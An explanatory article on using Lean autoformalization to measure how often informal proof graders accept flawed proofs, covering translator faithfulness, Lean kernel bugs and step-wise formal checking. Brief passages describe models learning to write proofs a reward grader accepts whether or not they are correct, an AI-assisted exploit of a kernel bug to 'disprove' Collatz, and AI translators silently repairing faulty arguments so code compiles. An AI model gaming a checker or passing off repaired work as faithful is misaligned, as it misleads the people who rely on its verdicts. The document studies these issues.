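# Using Autoformalization to Measure the Accuracy of Informal Proof Graders

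## What is a proof grader, and why is its accuracy hard to measure?

A proof grader reads a mathematical proof and judges whether it is correct. Graders include journal referees, examiners who mark students' answers and, more recently, language models. They mostly read informal proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose and formulas and leave out steps that the writer expects the reader to supply. Some graders return only a pass or fail, while others give marks for partial progress or judge each step separately.

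Model graders have become important because machines write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete, computer-checkable proof. A person or a model had to read the prose proofs of the rest. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after many of them have read, criticised and reused its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) objects to the October release on that ground, because human attention is scarce and large numbers of manuscripts use it up.

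In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports that many colleagues run their drafts through a model before posting them. He and his co-workers also used GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of preprints. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run such a check and fixed the errors it found. He adds that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that a model wrote. Without knowing the checker's own error rate, one cannot tell from these percentages whether the papers got better or the checker missed more errors.

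Other graders work on proofs that no person will ever read. A model writes many attempts at a problem, and the grader picks the one to keep. Or the grader's verdict serves as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to write proofs the grader accepts, whether or not they are correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes reliable checking as a bottleneck for both training and evaluation. Developers can make a grader stricter. For example, the pipeline in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) runs its grader eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimity makes acceptances more trustworthy, while a majority vote accepts more of the correct proofs. To choose between such rules, a developer has to know how often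 the grader accepts flawed proofs and how often it rejects correct ones.

### What to compare a verdict with

A calculation is easy to check against a known answer, but a proof can't be checked this way, because the claim is given in advance and every attempt ends by asserting it. A proof's correctness depends on whether every step follows from the ones before (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, *LeanPRM*, 2026). Suppose a student has to show that the sum of two even integers is even, and writes: "Let the numbers be 2*r* and 2*r*. Their sum is 4*r*, which is even." The conclusion is true and the algebra is right, but the argument covers only the case where the two numbers are equal.

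A reference solution is of limited help in grading because most theorems have several valid proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) told graders to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its approach. Checking final answers is not a good substitute for grading proofs either. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) gave models research-level problems that require a proof, along with follow-up questions that have checkable answers. In the current version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scores 75% on the follow-up questions but completely solves only an estimated 49% of the proof tasks.

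Expert judgment is therefore the usual standard, but it is slow and expensive. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours on some 1,300 proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof, for material no harder than an early graduate course. Two experts read each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Labeling individual steps multiplies the work. PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on short solutions to mathematics problems, required about 800,000 step labels. In research mathematics, few people are qualified to judge a proof. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

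Experts also disagree. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a team of five who graded competition proofs. Two of them first calibrated their marking on 108 solutions, and the team then graded more than 40% of the material twice. Even with a marking scheme, the graders had to talk through differences. Schmitt and colleagues had different mathematicians grade the same small set of answers. The scores matched exactly in 56.2% of cases and came within one point in 89.6%. Their scale runs only from 0 to 3, so the graders were at least two points apart in about one case in ten. Some of that disagreement must be about how much credit partial progress deserves rather than whether a proof is valid, but labels made from such scores still include it.

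When graders are scored against expert labels, a model is also marked wrong for finding a real error that the expert overlooked. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions to olympiad-style problems from 14 models. The average grades correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, and the researchers suspected that their grader sometimes caught points the humans had missed. They still advised keeping human checks on individual results. Average grades can agree closely even when many individual grades are wrong, because grades that are too harsh offset grades that are too lenient.

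### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Formal proof provides a standard that does not depend on how carefully somebody reads. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a proof. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, introduces Lean with the theorem about even numbers. A correct informal proof of this theorem might read as follows.

> Let *m* and *n* be even integers. Then *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s* for some integers *r* and *s*. Hence *m* + *n* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which is even.

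In Lean, the same theorem and proof can look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  use r + s
  rw [hr, hs]
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two integers, gives the names `hm` and `hn` to the assumptions that they are even, and states the conclusion. The rest is the proof. The two `obtain` lines unpack the definition of evenness to produce *r* and *s*. The next line gives *r* + *s* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*, and the last two substitute and do the algebra. Lean would reject the student's faulty argument because the assumptions yield one number for *m* and another for *n*, and nothing allows the writer to treat them as equal. A writer who has no proof yet can put `sorry` in its place, and Lean will accept the file with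 a warning.

Commands such as `use` and `ring` are tactics, small programs that build a fully detailed proof. Lean's small core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects that proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger Lean's soundness. The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, the main community library of definitions and theorems for Lean. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated by software. A proof can build directly on Mathlib if the library contains all the concepts it uses; otherwise, someone must formalize the missing background first.

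Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal statements or proofs into a formal language. In Lean, translating a statement means producing the part before `:=`, and translating a proof means producing the part after it. The kernel can check whether the formal proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot compare either with the original prose, which it has no access to. For this reason, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if they never write a Lean proof.

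Early work with large language models dealt with statements. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that OpenAI's Codex perfectly translated 38 of 150 competition problems into the proof assistant Isabelle. Models can now formalize whole research arguments. In August 2026, a model formalized in Lean every argument in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That November, Liehr and colleagues offered a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies only on its own contents and Mathlib. This progress makes it practical to check graders in bulk.

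### The measurement in five steps

Lee (2026) suggests in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a mathematician who doubts a proof can formalize it to see whether the argument fails. Measuring a grader's accuracy means doing this for many proofs and comparing the results with the grader's verdicts.

1. Collect informal proofs, valid and invalid, of the kind that the grader will meet in use.
2. Give the grader the prose alone and record its verdict. Marks need a cut-off: Gonzalez and colleagues counted 0.9 out of 1 or more as a pass.
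3. Formalize each statement and each proof, without showing the translator the verdict.
4. Run the Lean check, make sure that no `sorry` remains, and give the informal proof a formal label, "correct" or "incorrect". Some proofs may get no label because the check reaches no decision. The share that do get one is the coverage.
5. Sort the labelled proofs by verdict and label, and enter the four counts in a two-by-two table.

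Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a similar method to build a set of labelled proofs. They took about 17,800 theorem statements from public formal collections and had a model write each proof as numbered sentences, with a piece of Lean code for every sentence. They didn't show the model Lean's response, because it might then have fixed its errors or given up, and the genuine mistakes would have been lost. Lean checked the code, and a second model call sorted the failures into mathematical mistakes and syntax problems. After filtering, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs remained, with no human annotation. Because one model wrote the prose and code together, nobody had to translate a finished proof into Lean. Testing referees on existing papers does require that translation, which is harder.

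The table below shows invented results for 100 labelled proofs.

| | Formal label "correct" | Formal label "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Grader rejects | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid proofs that the grader accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. The grader's verdict matches the label on 84 of the 100 proofs, but that figure is a poor summary because a grader that accepted every proof would match the label on 60 of them while having a false acceptance rate of 100%.

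How far one can trust an accepted proof also depends on what share of the graded proofs are valid. In the table, 10 of the 64 accepted proofs are invalid, about 16%. If the same grader kept its two rates on 100 attempts at harder problems, of which only 20 were valid, it would accept 18 valid proofs and 20 invalid ones, so more than half of the proofs it accepted would be invalid.

Published pass rates can sometimes give a lower bound on a grader's false acceptance rate. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick, now an old model, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if the model passed every proof that the experts passed, the remaining 22.5 percentage points must have come from the 32.3% of proofs that the experts failed. Its false acceptance rate, judged by the expert labels, was therefore at least about 70%.

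Replacing expert labels with formal ones requires three assumptions. The first is statement faithfulness, which means that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. The second is argument faithfulness, which means that the formal proof follows the reasoning of the informal proof, including its mistakes. For example, if a student mistakenly wrote *r* twice and the translator wrote *r* and *s* instead, the translator would silently fix the mistake, and the faulty proof would be labeled "correct". The third is that when a proof fails to formalize, the cause is an error in the proof and not the translator, a gap in Mathlib or a shortage of computing time.

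## What does an accepted formal proof show about the written proof?

If the formal statement faithfully expresses the original claim and Lean accepts a proof of it, the claim is true. The written proof may still be wrong, because the formal proof can use a different argument. Graders judge the written proof, so the labels used to evaluate them also depend on whether the formal proof faithfully follows the written argument.

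### When does acceptance count?

A Lean file has to compile before it proves anything, and this can be hard to confirm for a very long proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. His machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

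A file that compiles may still contain a `sorry`, perhaps in an earlier lemma that the theorem uses. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom, or unproved assumption, on which a theorem depends, and any `sorry` appears in that list as `sorryAx`. According to Lean's reference manual, the list should contain only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom is an extra assumption, which could be the theorem itself.

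The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which include almost everything an automatic translator writes, in the malicious group. For such proofs the manual recommends comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a separately supplied statement.

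According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), even comparator was vulnerable to a bug in Lean's kernel that was exploited in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar used the bug in a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* by 3*N* + 1 always leads to 1. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel failed to check one kind of argument in certain definitions of data types. The bug could be exploited only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally processes a user's code. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour after the report. An independent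 checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that the disproof also exploited.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives some evidence in favor of second checkers. A search with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they do not show how often a second checker would catch a kernel error in ordinary use.

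The episode changed how one should run the check. In September, Lean's developers fixed three more soundness problems, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes to adversarial testing with AI. In October, Lean began to ship with four additional kernels and a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent if the set theory that the proof uses is consistent, though the compiler that builds the kernel could still have bugs. Con-leche rechecks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so the extra check takes little time for collections of ordinary proofs.

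A kernel bug could cause a proof of a false theorem to be labeled "correct", but only if the translator happened to write code that triggers the bug. A much more likely error is that the translator writes a sound proof that differs from the written one.

### Sound code from a faulty argument

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) starts with a school-level example, the theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is nonnegative whenever *x* ≥ −1. According to the written proof, −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root, so *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is nonnegative because both factors are.

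The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the proposed product equals −1. The proof finds the right roots but swaps their multiplicities. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The last step also fails, because *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1.

Bastounis and colleagues gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra as their own proof and asked for a version in Lean that compiles. The model worked out the correct multiplicities and returned a correct Lean proof. Such a proof can be very short:

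```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have put `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` on the right of the line that begins with `have`. The tactic `ring` would then have failed, exposing the mistake. Moving one exponent is a silent repair, like changing the student's second *r* to *s* in the proof about even numbers. The resulting label "correct" counts against any grader that rightly rejected the written proof.

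A translator can also replace a sound argument with a different one. For example, one theorem states that tr(*A*²) ≥ 0 for every real symmetric matrix *A*, where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The written proof changes to a basis in which *A* is diagonal, so that the trace of *A*² becomes the sum of the squares of *A*'s diagonal entries. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof leaves out the change of basis, writes the trace as the sum of all products *a*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼᵢ, and uses symmetry to turn each product into a square. Both proofs are valid, so the label "correct" is right here. But Lean did not check the change of basis, so the same code would have compiled even if the written proof had made an error in that step.

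Bastounis and colleagues trace this behavior to the way translators usually work. The translator drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step compares the draft with the original reasoning. If the written proof contains a real error, a faithful draft can never pass, so the translator can succeed only by departing from the text. Translating the finished Lean proof back into prose does not solve this problem, because someone still has to compare the two arguments and check that the back-translation is accurate.

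A translator cannot silently repair a proof of a false theorem, because a false theorem has no sound formal proof. A formal check is therefore much better at exposing false claims than bad arguments for true ones. Textbook exercises and competition problems mostly ask for proofs of true statements, so a strong translator instructed only to produce code that compiles could end up labeling every attempt at them "correct".

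### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code

Research papers offer examples too. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean formalization together. Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages of the paper with the corresponding Lean code.

One passage concerns functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a smooth function *F* whose average is zero, the paper solves the equation *N*φ = *F*, where *N* is the rate of change in a fixed direction, and bounds the solution φ in terms of *F*. Write ‖*F*‖ⱼ for the largest absolute value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *j* reaches. For every *m*, the two bounds are:

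```text
Paper:  ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:   ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

*C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m* but not on *F*. The Lean bound is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of *F*. Both proofs break *F* into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*. Up to constant factors, solving the equation can enlarge a wave by 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by |*k*|ᵐ. The paper controls *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, so the waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|) to the power −(*m* + 4). Multiplying these factors leaves the power −3, which is enough for the sum over *k* to converge in two dimensions. The Lean code allows one derivative for solving the equation, then calls a general lemma that uses four more to make the sum converge, although three would be enough here.

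Because of the extra derivative in the code, Lean checked a different inequality from the one in the paper. The extra derivative doesn't mean the paper has an error, since the arithmetic in the paper's version works. It doesn't harm the main theorem either, because *F* has derivatives of every order.

The other passage departs further from the paper. To show that two solutions of the same problem must coincide, the paper bounds an integral *I* that involves the difference between their pressures, in a region whose size grows with a number *R*. Let *B* measure the difference between their velocities in that region, and let *A* measure how sharply that difference varies from place to place. With *C* now standing for a constant that does not depend on *R*, the bounds are:

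```text
Paper:  |I| ≤ (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
Lean:   |I| ≤ C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]
```

The final terms agree once the factor 1/*R* is multiplied in. But *A* appears only in the Lean version, and the paper's other inequalities can't be used to eliminate it. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that link the velocities to the pressure here. The Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact about the same operators, together with a Sobolev inequality. This inequality bounds a function using its derivative, which introduces *A*.

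Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Their two examples don't show how common such gaps are in the rest of the code. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalizing the *results* of its papers, and code can do that without following the papers' proofs. The examples matter for grading because, if a referee claimed to have found a mistake in the written proof of either bound, the Lean code could not settle whether the referee was right.

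Comparing the passages by hand took a long time. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in just over three minutes, although the question identified the suspect passage. Models may therefore help audit translations as well as make them, but such an audit is another informal judgment with its own error rate.

### Is faithful translation impossible in principle?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they summarize, in strong terms, as showing that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop, and no program can do this correctly in every case.

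Bastounis and colleagues start their argument with a passage from an imaginary textbook. The book has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, *p*, the author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial if *r* exists, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such smallest number and *r* is undefined. Under their definition, a faithful translator must in that case refuse to translate the passage.

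To refuse in the right cases, the translator has to determine whether *n* exists. Polynomials with nine or more unknowns can encode computer programs. For any program, there is such a polynomial whose equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. Some *n* therefore leaves the equation without a solution exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can decide whether this happens for every polynomial, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. Adding more layers of "for every number" and "there is a number" to the definition makes the question even harder, without any upper limit.

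A translator that aims only for code that compiles will miss the problem. Suppose the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. Every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so the number in the textbook does not exist. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets *r* to 1 and the identity compiles.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no translator can answer correctly for every polynomial on the list. It doesn't show how often such cases occur in journals or exams, and in the example just given a line of algebra settles the question. It also doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes declines to answer but is right whenever it does answer. Such a translator would be acceptable for labeling proofs, though it would label fewer of them. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no general method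 can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof.

One can also question the requirement that a translator refuse undefined terms. An author who refers to the smallest number with some property should give a reason to believe that such a number exists. A translator can write that claim into the Lean code as a step that needs proof, without knowing whether it is true. If the written proof gives no reason and none is obvious, the step stays unproved, and the Lean code has the same gap as the written proof.

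The part of the theorem that still applies is a good reason not to expect a guarantee that covers every text. Experiments are needed to measure how often translators depart from ordinary proofs.

### How often do translators follow a planted mistake?

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed written proofs and checked whether the changes appeared in the translations. They used 744 problems with written solutions, 244 from the competition benchmark miniF2F and 500 from MATH-500. They made 2,637 edits, each in a single place. Some replaced a number, some reversed a symbol, such as ≤ to ≥, and others deleted the reason for a step but kept its conclusion.

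Suppose a solution derives 2*x* = 14 from 2*x* + 3 = 17 and concludes that *x* = 7, and the edit changes 14 to 16. A faithful translation contains the false equation 2*x* = 16, which Lean will reject. A translation that changes 16 back to 14 has repaired the proof. If the edit deletes a reason, a faithful translation leaves the claim it supported unproved or assumes it. A model judge sorted the translations into those that followed the edit, those that reverted to the original, and those it could not classify. It judged every translation by its content, whether or not the code compiled.

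Gui and colleagues tested seven systems. Only two, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were built to translate proofs. Four others are provers, which normally write a Lean proof for a given Lean statement, and the last, Gemini-3.1-Pro, is a general-purpose model. The table gives the share of miniF2F translations that reflected an edit to the proof, excluding unclear cases.

| System | Number changed | Symbol changed | Reason deleted |
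|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

Across both collections, the first five systems reproduced a changed number or symbol from the proof in their Lean code only 6.3% of the time on average. ProofBridge did so 41.8% of the time and ProofFlow 26.1%. But when an edited proof proposed to rewrite 4 as 5², even ProofBridge's Lean code rewrote 4 as 2².

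The smallest Kimina model's high score for deleted reasons is misleading, because the model left the proof empty in about two thirds of the translations that counted as faithful. Without those translations, its score on miniF2F falls to 12.9%. A weak translator can look faithful because it fails to prove things, while a stronger one hides the gap in the written proof by filling it.

Every system followed edits to the theorem statement more often than edits to the proof. ProofBridge, for example, followed 78.6% of number changes in miniF2F statements. The pattern fits a system that reads the statement, takes hints from the written proof and proves the theorem in its own way. Checking only whether a system follows the statement would therefore overstate how closely it follows the proof.

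Gui and colleagues also had two models reword every problem and its solution in four ways without changing the mathematics. They counted the translations that compiled and, according to the judge, matched both the statement and the proof. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% on one of the rewordings, while ProofBridge fell from 21.3% to 17.6% on two of them. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini-3.1-Pro on the original wording but lower on all four rewordings. The prose style of a sound proof can thus affect whether its translation passes both checks, though it should not affect the proof's label.

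A second model judge agreed with the first on 84.5% of a sample of verdicts about whether a translated proof matched its source, and a human reviewer agreed with 90 of 100 such verdicts. Errors on that scale could not turn 6% into a majority. A more serious limitation is that the systems were prompted for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repair. Instructions to preserve errors might have produced better results. The systems are also weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and the study does not test a current model with careful instructions. The cubic example suggests that greater ability alone will not help, since repairing an argument neatly requires a good understanding of the mathematics.

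### Checking one step at a time

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoided translation by having a model write each sentence together with its Lean code. For an existing proof, one can instead divide the text into small steps and have Lean check each one, which leaves a translator less room to depart from the written argument.

The cubic shows why the division matters. Let *a* be the assumption that *x* ≥ −1, *b* the claim that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and *c* the conclusion that *p*(*x*) ≥ 0. The written proof goes from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. The repaired Lean proof correctly shows that *a* implies *c*, but it does not use *b*. Requiring Lean to check that *a* implies *b* exposes the mistake, because *x* = 0 is a counterexample.

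The reason given for the step from *b* to *c* is wrong, because *x* − 1 can be negative. But Lean can still prove *c* if it may assume *b*, because the false factorization agrees with *p* only at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, where *p* is zero. Checking step by step can thus find the first error in a proof, but later steps may pass only because they assume something false.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a grader designed to find the first wrong step. A language model splits each step of the written proof into smaller ones, under instructions not to correct anything. For each small step, it records the facts available beforehand, the current goal and what the step changes. If a proof divides into cases where *m* is odd and where *m* is even, for example, the record branches, and each branch carries its own assumption. The model then scores how suspicious each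 step looks. The earliest suspicious step and up to six steps before it go on to closer inspection. In the olympiad proofs, this inspection covered about 31% of the small steps.

For each of these steps, FaithSieve formulates a claim that must hold if the step is valid. A case split, for instance, has to cover all the possibilities. Plain arithmetic goes to a calculator program. For other claims a model writes a Lean statement, and a separate check scores how faithfully that statement expresses the claim:

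> *S* = √(*P* × *C*) × *H*

*P* measures how well the Lean statement preserves the assumptions, and *C* how well it preserves the conclusion. Each is an average of scores between 0 and 1 for the individual parts. *H* is the average of five broader ratings, such as whether the implication points the right way and whether the statement is about the right objects. Suppose a step says that *xy* > 0 because *x* > 0 and *y* > 0, and the Lean statement omits *y* > 0. If the other parts match perfectly, *P* is 0.5 and *C* is 1. If *H* is 0.9, *S* is about 0.64. A model assigns all these ratings. A statement must reach a threshold both overall and on each of the most important ratings, so one with a reversed implication fails even if its average is high.

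The system looks for a Lean proof only after this. It tries to prove the claim or, if the step looks wrong, its negation. If it finds no proof within ten minutes, it records the result as inconclusive and does not count it as evidence of an error. A model combines the findings into a verdict.

In one published example, the Lean theorem is sound but the explanation printed below it is wrong. A written solution concludes from the equations 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14 that *a* = 4/3. Lean confirmed that this is impossible. Wang and colleagues then explain that the right value is 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* = 8/5.

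Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs that an older model, GPT-4o, had written for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level ones. Doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each proof and settled disagreements together. The table compares FaithSieve, running on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4 alone reading each proof once.

| | Olympiad: GPT-5.4 alone | Olympiad: FaithSieve | University: GPT-5.4 alone | University: FaithSieve |
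|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact first-error accuracy | 72.29% | 81.43% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| False acceptance rate | 4.06% | 4.06% | 5.71% | 8.57% |
| False rejection rate | 21.57% | 9.15% | 16.92% | 6.92% |

Exact accuracy means naming the right first error, or calling a valid proof correct. FaithSieve improved on this measure because it rejected far fewer valid proofs. It was no better at catching invalid ones. It accepted 8 of the 197 invalid olympiad proofs, the same number as GPT-5.4 alone, and 6 of the 70 invalid university proofs, compared with 4 for GPT-5.4. That difference of two proofs is too small to mean much, but the results do not support the hope that step-by-step formal checks catch errors that a good reader misses.

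Experts supplied the reference labels, so the experiment also tests how well formal evidence predicts expert judgment. FaithSieve agreed with the experts on whether a proof was valid for 328 of the 350 olympiad proofs and 185 of the 200 university proofs. This agreement is not due to Lean alone, because a model wrote the final verdicts. Wang and colleagues therefore replayed the olympiad runs with parts of the system removed. With small steps but no formal checks, exact accuracy was 73.43%, so the formal checks accounted for most of the gain. When the researchers kept the checks but relaxed the faithfulness threshold, the system could use formal evidence about the wrong claim, and exact accuracy was 70.86%, lower than GPT-5.4 achieved alone with no formal evidence.

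The filter responsible for the difference is unreliable. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements without knowing the filter's decisions. They judged 20 unfaithful, and the filter had accepted 13 of those. Splitting proofs into smaller steps also introduces errors. In an audit of 50 proofs, the steps preserved the original first error in 43. FaithSieve also uses about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per problem as a single reading by GPT-5.4.

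Using a system like FaithSieve to label proofs for testing other graders would raise two problems. First, FaithSieve sends only selected steps for checking, but a "correct" label that rests on Lean requires every step to pass. Second, it relies on a model to split the proof, judge the Lean statements and write the verdict. If the grader under test is a similar model, both may overlook the same mistakes, and the grader will look more accurate than it is.

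## Does the formal statement say what the original claim says?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. On Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. It amounts to this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes 0. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition, because writing down a false statement is not an error, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

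A wrong translation can also be true. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) In slightly tidied form, they are:

```lean
import Mathlib
variable {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ}

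-- A
theorem evt_a (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry

-- B: K may be empty
theorem evt_b (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry

-- C: "there is" and "for every" have changed places
theorem evt_c (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
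```

All three compile. In A, some point *x* of *K* has a value at least as large as the value at every point *y*, which is what the theorem means. B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no point where a maximum could occur. C requires only that for each *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), and *x* = *y* always works, so C is true of every function on every set, whether or not the function has a maximum.

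Like B, the English sentence doesn't say that the set must be nonempty, so B is the more literal translation. A is faithful only because mathematicians assume the set is nonempty when they read the sentence. Even A covers only sets of real numbers, although the theorem holds for compact sets in general. Faithfulness thus depends on what a competent reader would take the claim to mean, which a program can't look up.

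### Common causes

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh examined 400 translations by a system they do not name. They report that 19% of its translations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Four kinds of error, including missing hypotheses, swapped quantifiers and wrong types of object, accounted for 94% of the cases.

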